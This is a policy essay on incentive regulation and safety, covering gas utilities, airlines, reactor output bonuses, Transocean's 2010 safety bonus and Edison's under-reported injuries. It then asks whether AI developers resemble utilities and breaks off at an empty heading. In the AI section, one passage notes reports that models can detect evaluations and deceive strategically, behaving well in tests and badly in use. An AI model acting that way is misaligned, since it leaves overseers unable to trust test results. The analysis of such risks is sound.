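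The public benefit of stopping leaks was much larger than the value of the gas. Hausman and Muehlenbachs estimated it at $30 or more per 1,000 cubic feet, mostly because methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the climate. They estimated the benefit from fewer explosions at less than $2.74. Their study is therefore better evidence about waste and pollution than about fatal accidents, although repairing a leak removes all three problems.

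Replacing old pipes was far more expensive. Hausman and Muehlenbachs estimated that it cost utilities between $48 and $211 for each 1,000 cubic feet of leakage prevented. This is what we would expect if utilities were biased toward capital spending. Some replacement may still have been worthwhile, because a corroded pipe near houses can be much more dangerous than the average pipe.

The leak data are poor. Utilities calculate lost gas as the difference between what they buy and what they sell, and errors in metering and timing make the figure negative in about 30 per cent of observations across all utilities. The study's method allows for such errors but cannot remove them. Hausman and Muehlenbachs also had no unregulated gas networks to compare utilities with, so they used what a cost-cutting firm ought to do as the benchmark. They left PG&E out because the San Bruno explosion happened in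 the year the new rules took effect.

Too much pressure to cut costs did not cause these leaks. A utility that had to pay for its lost gas would have spent more on repairs, and its pipes would probably have been safer.

### Airlines with little profit

Safety may depend on how profitable a firm is, as well as on how much of a cost saving it keeps. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because an accident itself lowers profits, which could have produced a false result. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign airports, operations in Alaska, and changes in conditions that affected every airline.

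A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with about 7 per cent fewer accidents. At the average rate for 1981–86, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is barely statistically significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline's more and less profitable years. This counts against the explanation that good managers both earn more and have fewer accidents.

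The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample. When Rose compared each of those airlines with itself over time, a five-point fall in the margin went with about 15 per cent more accidents. She found no clear effect for the largest airlines. Less serious incidents followed a similar pattern in 1981–86, except that the most profitable of the large airlines reported more of them. Safety-conscious airlines may report more incidents because they look harder for them, so accidents are the more reliable measure.

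Rose suggests that an airline short of money may be unable to finance maintenance or training, or may worry less about an accident because limited liability caps its losses. Larger airlines may raise money more easily, or the federal safety regulator may watch them more closely.

Competition by itself did not have the same effect as low profits. The American government stopped regulating airlines' fares and routes in 1978, and Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987), an earlier paper, found weak evidence that accident rates improved relative to the previous trend. The level of a price cap may therefore affect safety separately from the share of savings the firm keeps. A cap that leaves a small firm close to insolvency is a particular concern.

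The relationship may not be linear. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University later found that airlines' accident risk was highest when they were very close to their financial targets, and fell as they moved further above or below them. Perhaps managers just short of a target can reach it by postponing a little maintenance, while those far below it cannot. If so, a bonus for meeting a budget could be dangerous even in a profitable company.

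### When an unsafe plant loses revenue

What a firm does depends on how much it pays for a precaution and how much it loses without one. Let c be the yearly cost of the precaution, b the share of that cost the firm bears, L the expected yearly loss from lost output that the precaution prevents, and m the share of that loss the firm bears. The precaution raises the firm's profit if

m × L > b × c

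Suppose $1m of maintenance a year prevents one four-day reactor shutdown a year, which would cost $1.8m in lost output.

| Who pays | Cost of maintenance to the firm, $m | Shutdown loss avoided by the firm, $m | Firm's gain from maintenance, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears all of both | 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| Firm bears 10% of both | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Firm bears all of the maintenance, 10% of the shutdown | 1.0 | 0.18 | −0.82 |

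An independent reactor owner is close to the first row. A regulated utility that passes on most of its costs is closer to the second, where maintenance is still profitable, but by so little that a busy manager might not bother with it. Raising b and m together makes the firm more careful, but raising b alone produces the third row, where the firm cuts maintenance and customers pay for the shutdowns.

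Gas networks often resemble the third row. Between price reviews, the company bears the full cost of an inspection but rarely loses revenue when it neglects its pipes. Strong incentives to cut costs therefore seem to improve safety where an unsafe plant soon loses revenue, and to reduce it where neglect stays hidden or someone else pays for it.

This condition fits the cases, but it was based on them, so they cannot test it. Researchers could instead compare different precautions within the same reactors. If the explanation is right, the sales should have reduced faults that stop a reactor from generating power more than they reduced lapses in site security or spent fuel storage. Equal improvement in both would suggest that the new owners were simply better managers.

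A safety regulator can create some of the missing loss by closing plants that break the rules. If the NRC discovered a neglected precaution in one year out of five and closed the reactor for 30 days each time, the owner would expect to lose about $2.7m a year. That would justify a good deal of maintenance that doesn't increase output. The regulator of a city's only gas network has to rely on fines, because closing the network in January would leave households without heat.

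## Can safety be measured well enough to pay for?

An independent reactor owner loses money whenever its plant stops, which gives it a reason to maintain its equipment. By the end of the 1980s, some American states were trying to give regulated utilities a similar reason by rewarding or penalising them according to how much electricity their reactors produced. Output is easy to measure, but whether it is a good guide to safety depends partly on how the state uses it to set the rewards and penalties.

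### Paying reactors for output

A typical measure was the capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it could generate at full power all year. Some schemes had what the NRC called a "sharp threshold", where a utility that narrowly missed its target had to pay much or all of the cost of replacement electricity.

Suppose a state requires a reactor to reach a capacity factor of 70 per cent each year and charges the utility $10m for any shortfall. On 20 December, the reactor needs five more days at full power to reach the target. Engineers then find a worn valve that will take ten days to replace. If the utility shuts down the reactor at once, it will get only one more day of output that year and miss the target by four days. If it waits until 1 January, it will meet the target and have a whole year to make up the ten days.

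Waiting is worth $10m to the utility. If running on the worn valve adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would cost the utility $1bn, the utility's expected loss from waiting is $100,000. The table compares this rule with two others, using the earlier figure of $450,000 a day for replacement electricity.

| Rule | Charge if the utility repairs now, $m | Charge if it waits until January, $m | Gain from waiting, $m |
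|---|---|---|---|
| $10m for any shortfall | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| $450,000 for each day the reactor is closed | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| No charge within five percentage points of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second and third rules the utility gains nothing by waiting, so even a small risk is reason enough to repair the valve now. The third rule has what regulators call a null zone, a range around the target in which the utility neither gains nor loses. This rule works only if the charge starts small just outside the zone. If the utility owes $10m as soon as its performance drops below 65 per cent, it faces the same temptation to wait near that threshold.

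NRC staff set out the agency's position in *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), a final policy statement submitted to the commissioners that May. They objected to sharp thresholds, the lack of null zones and short measuring periods. They suggested a rolling average over three or four years, so that a utility would gain little by moving a repair from December to January.

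They also objected to states basing payments on the NRC's own plant ratings, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. The ratings did not cover every important activity, and inspectors did not base them on absolute quantities. If payments depended on the ratings, a utility might choose repairs that raised its score quickly over repairs that did more for safety.

The NRC was willing to accept other features. A state could set the target at the industry's average and offer equal chances of reward and penalty. It could also let a utility "bank" a good year against a bad one, or judge all its plants together. Either option makes it cheaper to close one reactor for repairs.

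The NRC believed that the schemes had not yet affected reactor safety much. According to *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities*, a memorandum by the agency's secretary, Chilk (1990), its chairman had thought a policy statement unnecessary at the time. Many utilities wanted the NRC to discourage the schemes unless someone could show that they promoted safety. Most of the state commissions that commented said that rational schemes did no harm. New York, for example, already used a sliding scale and left utilities alone if they were close to the industry average.

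PG&E offered its Diablo Canyon plant as a model. Under a settlement that California approved in 1988, the company bore the risk of equipment failures and long shutdowns for 28 years, so it had little to gain from postponing repairs. PG&E was defending its own contract, but its reasoning matches the NRC's. Still, paying for output, like relying on market prices, gives owners little reason to take precautions that rarely affect output.

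### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

A more direct approach is to pay for having few accidents. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 while drilling the Macondo well for BP. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees.

Safety made up a quarter of the cash bonus that Transocean's executives could earn that year. Half of the safety part depended on the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than minor first aid per 200,000 hours worked, according to an amended pay disclosure from Transocean. The other half depended on a severity score. Managers scored each incident by the harm it might have caused, from 1 point for an injury needing minor first aid to 30 for a death.

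| Year | Injury rate | Severity score | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 (43.5 by the later method) | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

The injury rate fell each year while the number of deaths rose. Transocean told shareholders that by these standards 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". It quoted that statement in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose staff had asked it to justify the claim (Transocean, 2011).

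The formula gave 95.2 per cent of the target payment for injuries and 134.8 per cent for severity, or 115 per cent for safety as a whole. Nine deaths barely affected the payment. The injury rate counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches, and Transocean's staff had about 150 recordable injuries in 40.4 million hours of work. The severity score for the year was 7,133 points, so if each death scored 30 points, the nine deaths contributed less than 4 per cent of the total.

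Transocean's directors could override the formula, and had cancelled the safety part of the bonus for 2008 and the entire bonus for 2009 because of deaths. For 2010, they cancelled only the injury half of the safety part. Executives received 44.8 per cent of their target bonus instead of the roughly 57 per cent the formula would have given them. Safety contributed about 17 of the 44.8 points and the installation of a new computer system the other 28, because the executives had missed their targets for cash flow and new rigs. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, put the bonuses for five executives at $898,282. The executives later said they would give their safety bonuses to the victims' families (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

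The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that Transocean and BP had largely judged safety by routine injuries such as trips and falls, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012). The handrails and gloves that prevent many of those injuries do not keep gas out of a well. In its final report, the board (2016) concluded that Transocean's bonuses had not focused enough on process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and large leaks.

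BP and Transocean had also had near misses with lessons for Macondo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). An injury rate doesn't count events in which nobody is hurt. Transocean's severity score could count such an event, but for at most 30 points among thousands.

Three years at one company cannot show how injury rates and disasters are generally related, and a well-run company may do well on both. But Transocean's formula would have paid above target for safety in the year of the explosion, so a low injury rate is at best weak evidence that a company is controlling its worst risks.

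### Injuries that go unreported

An injury rate also depends on whether people report injuries. From 1997 to 2003, California rewarded Southern California Edison, a large electricity company, for having few injuries among its own employees. The CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking* (2008) gives the first benchmark as 13.0 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours, including those that needed only first aid. Edison earned a reward if its rate was below 12.7 and paid a penalty if it was above 13.3.

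Edison collected $20m and requested another $15m. In 2004, its own investigators found that it had been undercounting first-aid cases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine*, safety managers at its San Onofre nuclear plant had recorded injuries as happening at home and logged lost time as holiday or sick leave. They had also pressed doctors to close wounds with adhesive strips instead of stitches. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Edison partly blamed the bonuses it paid staff for avoiding injuries, and found at least four cases in which a supervisor had pressed an employee not to report an injury or to delay reporting it.

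The CPUC lowered the benchmark to 9.8 in 2002 and 8.6 in 2003, each time using the latest seven years of reported injuries. Work may have become safer, but every injury that staff hid also lowered the next benchmark, making it harder to meet with honest reporting.

Edison had to refund the $20m and give up its claim to the $15m. Taking back a false reward does little to deter cheating, because a company that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had been honest. If a company has a one-in-five chance of being caught claiming $35m falsely, the fine on top of the refund must exceed $140m to make cheating unprofitable. The CPUC fined Edison $30m, which also covered falsified customer surveys. In a later settlement described by the CPUC, Edison agreed not to propose another employee-safety incentive for shareholders until it had completed its 2015 rate-case cycle.

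Researchers know little about how often bonuses cause under-reporting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked for studies published between 2001 and 2011 and found only two that had tested whether incentive programmes affected reporting (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012). Neither found a relationship. Experts and industry officials nevertheless told GAO that rewards for low injury rates might discourage reporting. The Edison case shows that rewards can discourage reporting on a large scale, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

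The alternative is to reward particular actions, such as reporting a hazard. GAO estimated that 22 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded low injury rates in 2010 and 14 per cent rewarded safe behaviour. BP's refinery in Texas City had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting dangerous conditions.

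### Workplaces chosen for their low injury rates

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, runs a recognition scheme called the Voluntary Protection Programs. Members are exempt from routine inspections. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes them as employers with exemplary safety systems and relatively low injury rates. To remain a member, a workplace must keep its average injury rate below its industry's published average for one of the latest three years.

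Members' low injury rates don't show that the scheme makes workplaces safer, because OSHA admits workplaces that already have low rates, and some of those will have been lucky. Imagine 1,000 equally dangerous factories, each of which has three injuries a year on average. In any one year, about 420 will have two or fewer. If OSHA admitted those 420, their average for that year would be 1.4 injuries, less than half the industry's average, although they were no safer than the rest. The following year, their average would return to about three.

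Factories that hide injuries will also find it easier to join, and their exemption from routine inspections then makes the hidden injuries harder to find. OSHA considers more than injury counts when it selects members, so the real scheme is better than this example. To find out whether membership itself improves safety, researchers would have to compare members with similar non-members over time, preferably using injuries that are hard to conceal, such as deaths and amputations.

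### Why a clean record says little about disasters

Honest reporting would not solve the problem of rare disasters, which even a dangerous network can avoid for decades. At a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the gas network's chance of going ten years without a major accident is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰ ≈ 99.0%

If it doubles its risk, its chance becomes

(1 − 2/1,000)¹⁰ ≈ 98.0%

A regulator that paid the firm $1m for every year without an accident would pay it an average of $999,000 a year at the lower risk and $998,000 at the higher one. Doubling the risk would therefore cost the firm $1,000 a year, which is too little to deter a firm that could save $4m by cancelling its leak surveys.

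Collecting data from more firms over more years helps only slowly. To detect a doubling of the risk with reasonable confidence, a regulator would need records covering about 10,000 network-years, which would take a century to collect from 100 similar networks. It would expect ten accidents at the normal risk and 20 at the doubled risk. If it treated 16 or more as proof that the risk had doubled, it would wrongly accuse the industry about 5 per cent of the time when the risk was normal, and miss a real doubling about 16 per cent of the time.

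The regulator can do better by measuring the steps that lead to a disaster. Suppose a drilling company has ten "kicks" a year, in which oil or gas pushes into the well. The crew fails to respond in time to one in 100, and the last safety valve fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of a blowout is

10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000

If the crew's failure rate doubles, so does the chance of a blowout. A regulator could detect the doubling by running 1,000 drills, where it would expect 10 failures at the normal rate and 20 at the doubled rate. Those are the same numbers as before, but the regulator can run the drills across a fleet in a year or two.

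The formula probably underestimates how often the two failures happen together, because a company that trains its crews badly is likely to neglect its valves as well. The drills may therefore show that risk is rising without showing how high it is.

### What regulators measure instead, and how firms can cheat

Regulators have several substitutes for counting disasters. A firm can improve its score on any of them without becoming safer.

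| Measure | How a firm can improve the number alone | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of equipment | Inspect the soundest sections, or grade them generously | Choose the sections and repeat some inspections |
| Precursor events, such as near misses | Stop reporting them, or classify them as something else | Use automatic recordings |
| Audits and grades | Prepare for the visit and fix only what inspectors look for | Arrive unannounced and vary the subjects |
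| Modelled risk | Choose assumptions that make planned work look valuable | Compare forecasts with small failures |

Letting a firm choose the sample is especially dangerous. California's scheme also rewarded Edison for satisfied customers, but the survey about meter reading covered only customers whom meter readers had flagged by pressing a button after a memorable conversation. A meter reader who had just argued with a customer could choose not to press it. Edison offered to refund those rewards. A gas company that decides which joints an auditor will dig up could likewise leave out the bad ones.

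It is hard to base pay on the number of near misses, because a bonus for having few will discourage reports and a bonus for reporting many will encourage trivial ones. For offshore drilling, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggested measuring, among other things, whether crews responded to kicks in time. This is a better basis for pay than the number of kicks because sensors can record the response and, if the regulator has the sensor data, a crew does not gain by denying that a kick happened.

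Penalising a firm for its own frank reports can also make later reports less frank. Some commenters on the NRC's statement argued that state regulators should not use a utility's analysis of what went wrong to decide which costs to disallow. Utilities would clearly benefit from such a rule, but an engineer whose honest report costs the company $10m may write a vaguer one next time.

Ofgem and California use modelled risk, the only measure that covers some disasters, but its most important forecasts are the hardest to check.

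### Designing the payment

The evidence supports paying for safety on a sliding scale, over several years and using several measures. That way, nobody stands to gain or lose $10m because of what happens on one day in December. One exception is a death. Although cancelling a whole bonus after a death creates a sharp threshold, a death is much harder to hide than a cut hand, so a company may reasonably do it, as Transocean did for 2009.

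The measures also need to cover different dangers. Transocean used two measures, but both depended mainly on routine incidents. A better formula would have included the amount of overdue maintenance and tests of the equipment that prevents blowouts.

Someone outside the firm has to check the figures. Edison's own auditors looked into an anonymous letter about its customer surveys in March 2003 and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second anonymous letter that November led the company to hire outside lawyers, and a wider investigation eventually exposed the unreported injuries. A regulator that relies on a company's reports should therefore take its own samples and protect employees who contact it. It also needs the power to recover payments years later and to impose fines large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

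Putting executives' pay at risk helps, but threatening to cancel it after a disaster is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. Transocean's chief executive had a target bonus of $900,000 for 2010 and share awards with a target value of $5.4m. Half of the bonus depended on cash flow, and each extra $10m above the target would have added about $8,000 to the bonus. Suppose an executive with that contract could save $10m by skipping maintenance, and that this doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

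| What the executive would lose | Amount at stake | Expected cost of doubling the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety part of the bonus, after a disaster | $225,000 | $225 |
| Whole bonus and share awards, after a disaster | $6.3m | $6,300 |
| $100,000 tied to completing maintenance, if inspectors have a one-in-five chance of noticing | $100,000 | $20,000 |

The risk of losing everything after a disaster would not outweigh the $8,000 gain, although the executive would also risk dismissal and disgrace. The risk of losing a much smaller payment tied to the maintenance itself would outweigh the gain, because an inspector is far more likely to find a missed repair than the well is to blow out.

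## Do AI developers resemble the firms these rules were built for?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may lack advantages that drilling and electricity companies have. Inspectors may be unable to check developers' safety work the way they can check whether a rig's crew has serviced a valve. Developers may also be unable to recover the cost of that work from customers, as an electricity company usually can because its customers have no other supplier. No government sets AI developers' prices or the return they earn, so a rule that adjusts a firm's allowed return could not apply to them unless a law created one. The usual justification for such a law is that the industry is a natural monopoly, and scholars disagree about whether AI is one.

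### The case for treating AI as a utility

A developer spends a great deal on training a model and much less each time a customer uses it. *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) concluded that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where these fixed costs are very high and network effects are strong, meaning that a product gets better as more people use it. In AI, more users could supply more data, which would improve the model and attract still more users. Narechania suggested that regulation like that of railways and telephone networks could limit intrusive data collection and discrimination.

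Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, came to a similar view of the most capable models. They thought that shortages of computing power, data and skilled staff would also keep rivals out, but they expected intense competition among models slightly behind the best. They argued that if one or a few firms dominated the frontier, regulators might have to treat them much like public utilities, ensuring reasonable prices and setting quality standards, including standards for safety.

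*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing (renting out computers), models, and the applications people use. It suggests different rules for different layers. It finds chips and cloud computing highly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the cloud market, according to Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*.

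| Layer | Rules that Narechania and Sitaraman suggest |
|---|---|
| Chips | Serve customers equally while chips are scarce |
| Cloud computing | Stay out of the model business, or serve every developer on the same published terms; make it easier to switch provider |
| Models | Give application developers equal access; share some improvements with competitors |

They also described how regulators set utilities' prices, but for cloud companies they proposed only that prices be public and the same for everyone. A cloud company could follow that rule and still charge everyone too much.

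A legislature may not need to prove that AI is strictly a natural monopoly. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) notes that American law has at various times treated grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths as utilities. Lawmakers judged such businesses by their resemblance to other utilities, which tend to provide services that many other activities depend on, in markets where something weakens competition, such as the cost of switching suppliers. Sitaraman therefore asks which layers of AI warrant regulation and which tools suit each one.

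### The case against

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the market for AI models is fiercely competitive and will probably stay that way. Within two or three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each had a plausible claim to the world's best model. Prices also fell quickly. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it charged customers $10 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was more capable and cost $1.25.

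The leading developer has changed several times in three years, which is better evidence of competition than the fall in price. A monopolist whose costs were dropping that fast would probably cut its prices too, but it would be unlikely to lose its lead that often.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100m on training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5m. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that other companies can now copy DeepSeek's method. They also cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They argue that if the cost of laying track had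 fallen that fast in the 19th century, a second railway could soon have competed with the first.

They also doubt that network effects matter much. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This requires well-designed problems more than data from ordinary users.

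The two sides agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition just behind the frontier, and Goldstein and Salib accept that only about four firms operate at it. They disagree about how long a lead lasts, which Goldstein and Salib put at about six months. If leaders began to extend their lead, perhaps because they kept their methods secret or rivals could not obtain enough chips, the case for utility regulation would be stronger. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that large companies could use their control of chips and cloud computing to hold back makers of free models. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so they do not really answer that warning.

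Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would not regulate it as one for now, because a utility regulator has to decide what a good product is, and leading researchers disagree about how to build better AI. Goldstein and Salib also quote a textbook's warning that regulation often outlasts the monopoly that justified it. Narechania and Sitaraman think the AI supply chain is stable enough to regulate, even though the technology is changing quickly. Their view seems more convincing for cloud computing than for models.

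### Where the two sides stand on safety

This dispute is mostly about prices, access and innovation. Goldstein and Salib oppose utility regulation but want governments to regulate serious dangers. They mention terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and AI systems whose ability to pursue long-run goals outpaces people's ability to control them. They do not think tools designed for monopolies suit these dangers. Vipra and Korinek would include safety among the standards a utility regulator enforces. Both sides therefore accept safety rules, and a legislature could adopt them without deciding whether AI is a natural monopoly.

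Some supporters of treating AI as a utility cite safety as one reason. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) urges the political left to take both AI's safety risks and its threat to people's livelihoods very seriously. But Sitaraman's list of the main goals of utility law, which includes reliable service, fair prices, universal access and support for democracy, does not include preventing accidents. Other proposals also concentrate on access and market structure. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a list of work from the centre Sitaraman directs, includes a plan to stop model developers from choosing winners among the start-ups that depend on them. Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?*, wants AI governance to pay more attention to the huge datasets used in training.

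An equal-access rule could even make a model less safe. If a developer has to serve everyone, it may struggle to turn away a customer it suspects of planning a cyberattack. Utility law usually allows some exceptions, but a legislature would have to write an exception for safety carefully, because a developer could use it as an excuse to refuse a competitor.

More competition would not necessarily make AI safer. Vipra and Korinek point out that competing firms may release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a firm with less competition can give more weight to the harm it might cause. But if most industries relied on one or two models, a single fault could do damage across the economy at once. A dominant firm might also gain too much influence over its regulator. Vipra and Korinek do not claim to know which of these effects is larger.

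Leading AI developers also differ from gas networks in having competitors that can quickly match their capabilities. When a regulator pays the local gas company to replace a dangerous pipe, that removes the danger from the street. If a regulator paid only the leading AI developers to prevent misuse, another developer might release a free model with the same dangerous capabilities six months later.

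### Five conditions

The four ways of rewarding safety rely on conditions that a gas network meets at least partly.

| Condition | Gas network | AI developer | Reward that fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator controls revenue | Yes | No | Return on capital; price cap |
| Customers cannot leave | Largely true | Mostly untrue | Return on capital |
| Assets last for decades | Yes | Not models | Return on capital |
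| Someone can measure the risk | Partly | Only for some steps | Payment for risk reduction |
| The firm can pay for the harm | For small accidents | For small and some large accidents | Liability |

If Goldstein and Salib are right about competition, a price cap would be largely redundant. A developer whose rivals hold its price down already keeps most of what it saves, including money saved by skipping safety tests. The other half of that arrangement, a legal safety standard enforced by inspectors, doesn't require price controls, but inspectors must be able to check whether developers meet it.

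### Customers who can leave

A regulator can promise a gas company that customers will repay its safety spending, but an AI developer's customers can go elsewhere.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $10bn a year, spends $5bn on running its models, and wants to spend another $500m on safety. If it absorbs the cost, $4.5bn is left for training, other expenses and profit. If it instead raises prices by 5 per cent and keeps all its customers, the increase covers the whole $500m. But if 20 per cent of customers switch to a cheaper rival, only $3.9bn is left, even though the developer spends less on running its models. The developer is better off absorbing the cost if the price rise would drive away more than about 9 per cent of customers.

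A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this problem, because all of them would face the same cost and customers would gain less by switching. Customers could still move to a developer outside the country or to a free model that they run themselves. A government could avoid the problem by using tax revenue to pay developers for measured reductions in risk. It would not need to control what developers charge, but taxpayers would bear the cost of making a commercial product safer.

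### OpenAI's cap on investors' profits

Until 2025 OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn, which may sound like an allowed return. As Vipra and Korinek describe it, a non-profit owned most of the company. Outside investors could receive profits up to a multiple of their initial investment, and the rest went to the non-profit. OpenAI negotiated the multiple separately with each investor.

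An investor who put in $1bn under a cap of ten times could receive at most $10bn. That would be a return of about 26 per cent a year if the whole sum arrived after ten years, and about 12 per cent if it arrived after 20. The cap therefore did not fix an annual rate of return the way a regulator does. It also did not limit what customers paid or guarantee that investors would get their money back.

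OpenAI's cap on investors' returns also did not repay safety spending. While investors were below the cap, any profit lost to a safety project could come out of their share. Once they reached it, the non-profit would have borne the cost, and investors would no longer have gained from cutting safety work. Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that OpenAI was still far from reaching the cap. They reported a cap of 100 times for Microsoft's $10bn investment, but that figure is doubtful because they took it from a 2019 article. For comparison, they noted that the top 1 per cent of American venture capital funds generate about 29 times the money paid in.

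The cap might have mattered for a gamble with an enormous payoff, because investors would not have received anything above the cap. It would have had little effect on an ordinary decision about whether to pay for another month of tests.

### Assets that lose their value quickly

If a law created an allowed return for AI developers, the regulator would have to decide what belonged in the rate base. A trained model is an awkward asset to include because the cost of replacing it can fall faster than its value in the rate base. Suppose a developer spends $100m training a model, and the regulator lets it recover the money over five years with a return of 8 per cent. At the start of the third year, $60m remains in the rate base. Customers would pay $24.8m that year, $20m for depreciation and $4.8m for the return. If training costs had halved every eight months, a rival could by then train an equally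 good model from scratch for $12.5m, and customers who were free to leave would do so.

Data centres fit these rules better than models do because they last longer and their ownership is more concentrated than any other part of the industry except chips. A regulator could apply an allowed return to them much as it does to power stations. But a company that only rents out computers does not decide how a developer trains a model or tests it for dangerous behaviour, so the reward would go to the wrong firm.

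Capital bias could do more harm in a company that both owns data centres and trains models than in a gas utility. Suppose a regulator allows a return 2 percentage points above the cost of capital. A new $10bn data centre would earn shareholders an extra $200m in its first year, while safety researchers' wages would earn them nothing. An unnecessary gas pipe wastes money but is otherwise harmless, whereas a developer could use an unnecessary data centre to train a more powerful model, and could describe the data centre as equipment for safety research.

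### Measuring the risk

For rare disasters, accident records would help a regulator even less in AI than in gas. To detect a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk, a regulator would need a century of records from 100 gas networks. With only five AI developers, it would need 2,000 years of records, and their products change every few months.

Testing the separate steps that lead to a disaster is more promising. Suppose that 100 people a year try to use a model to plan a mass attack. The model's safeguards fail one time in 100, and one person in 1,000 who gets help goes on to commit an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The yearly chance of an attack is

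100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000

If an attack would cause $100bn of damage, the expected harm is $100m a year, and a developer that halved the failure rate of its safeguards would reduce it by $50m. A regulator could check the failure rate by having its staff make thousands of attempts to get past the safeguards, but it could not check what share of the people who get help would succeed in an attack. The $50m estimate assumes that one in 1,000 would. If the true figure were one in 100, the improvement would be worth $500m a year, and if it were one in 10,000, only $5m.

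That uncertainty makes it hard to set the total payment, but it matters less when the regulator compares two safeguards against the same danger. A safeguard that fails half as often removes more risk, whatever the last number is. The tests could help a regulator rank developers' safeguards before anyone could put a reliable dollar value on them. Comparing safeguards against different dangers, such as weapons and loss of control, would be much harder.

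A model might also behave well in a test and badly in use. Jacobin cites a report that new models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, and that models are capable of strategic deception. A gas company could similarly mislead an auditor by choosing which joints to dig up, but an AI developer may not know that its test results are misleading.

A regulator would also need to know what the developer had spent and why. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the product easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably put the cost under either safety or product development. Relabelling ordinary spending as safety spending would therefore be easier than in a gas company, where an inspector can at least see that a new valve exists. A payment based on test results avoids the accounting problem, but the regulator would need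 access to the model, including unreleased versions.

### Paying for the harm

Liability does not depend on controlling a developer's prices, but the developer must be able to pay damages. Goldstein and Salib mention AI companies with valuations above $500bn, far more than the $1bn the gas network owned. Suppose a company worth $500bn faces a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $1tn of damage. Expected harm is $1bn a year, but shareholders can lose only $500bn, so their expected loss is $500m a year. They would support a precaution only if it prevented at least twice as much harm as it cost, compared with six times for the gas network.

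Liability might therefore work fairly well for a large developer and an accident of moderate size. But much of a developer's valuation reflects profits that investors hope for, and these could disappear after a disaster, leaving victims with far less than $500bn. Goldstein and Salib also note that frontier developers were still losing money, which they attribute mainly to heavy spending on research and growth.

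Strong competition could make the problem worse. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10tn a year by 2045 but earn a margin of only 1 per cent, or $100bn. They consider this a good outcome for society because most of the benefit of AI would go to other people. It is less attractive for liability, because a company in that position would need ten years of profit to pay for a $1tn accident and could double its profit by saving 1 per cent of revenue on safety work.

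A small company could train a model cheaply, give it away, and own too little to pay for the damage if someone used it to cause harm. If the company were required to carry insurance, its insurer could pay, provided that one was willing to sell the policy without a reliable estimate of the risk.

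## Rewards proposed for safety work by AI developers

Proposals to reward AI developers for safety work rely on taxes, lawsuits and private inspectors. The simplest ones pay a developer for what it spends on safety. They share the main weakness of cost-of-service regulation, because spending is easier to report than to judge.

### A tax credit for safety research

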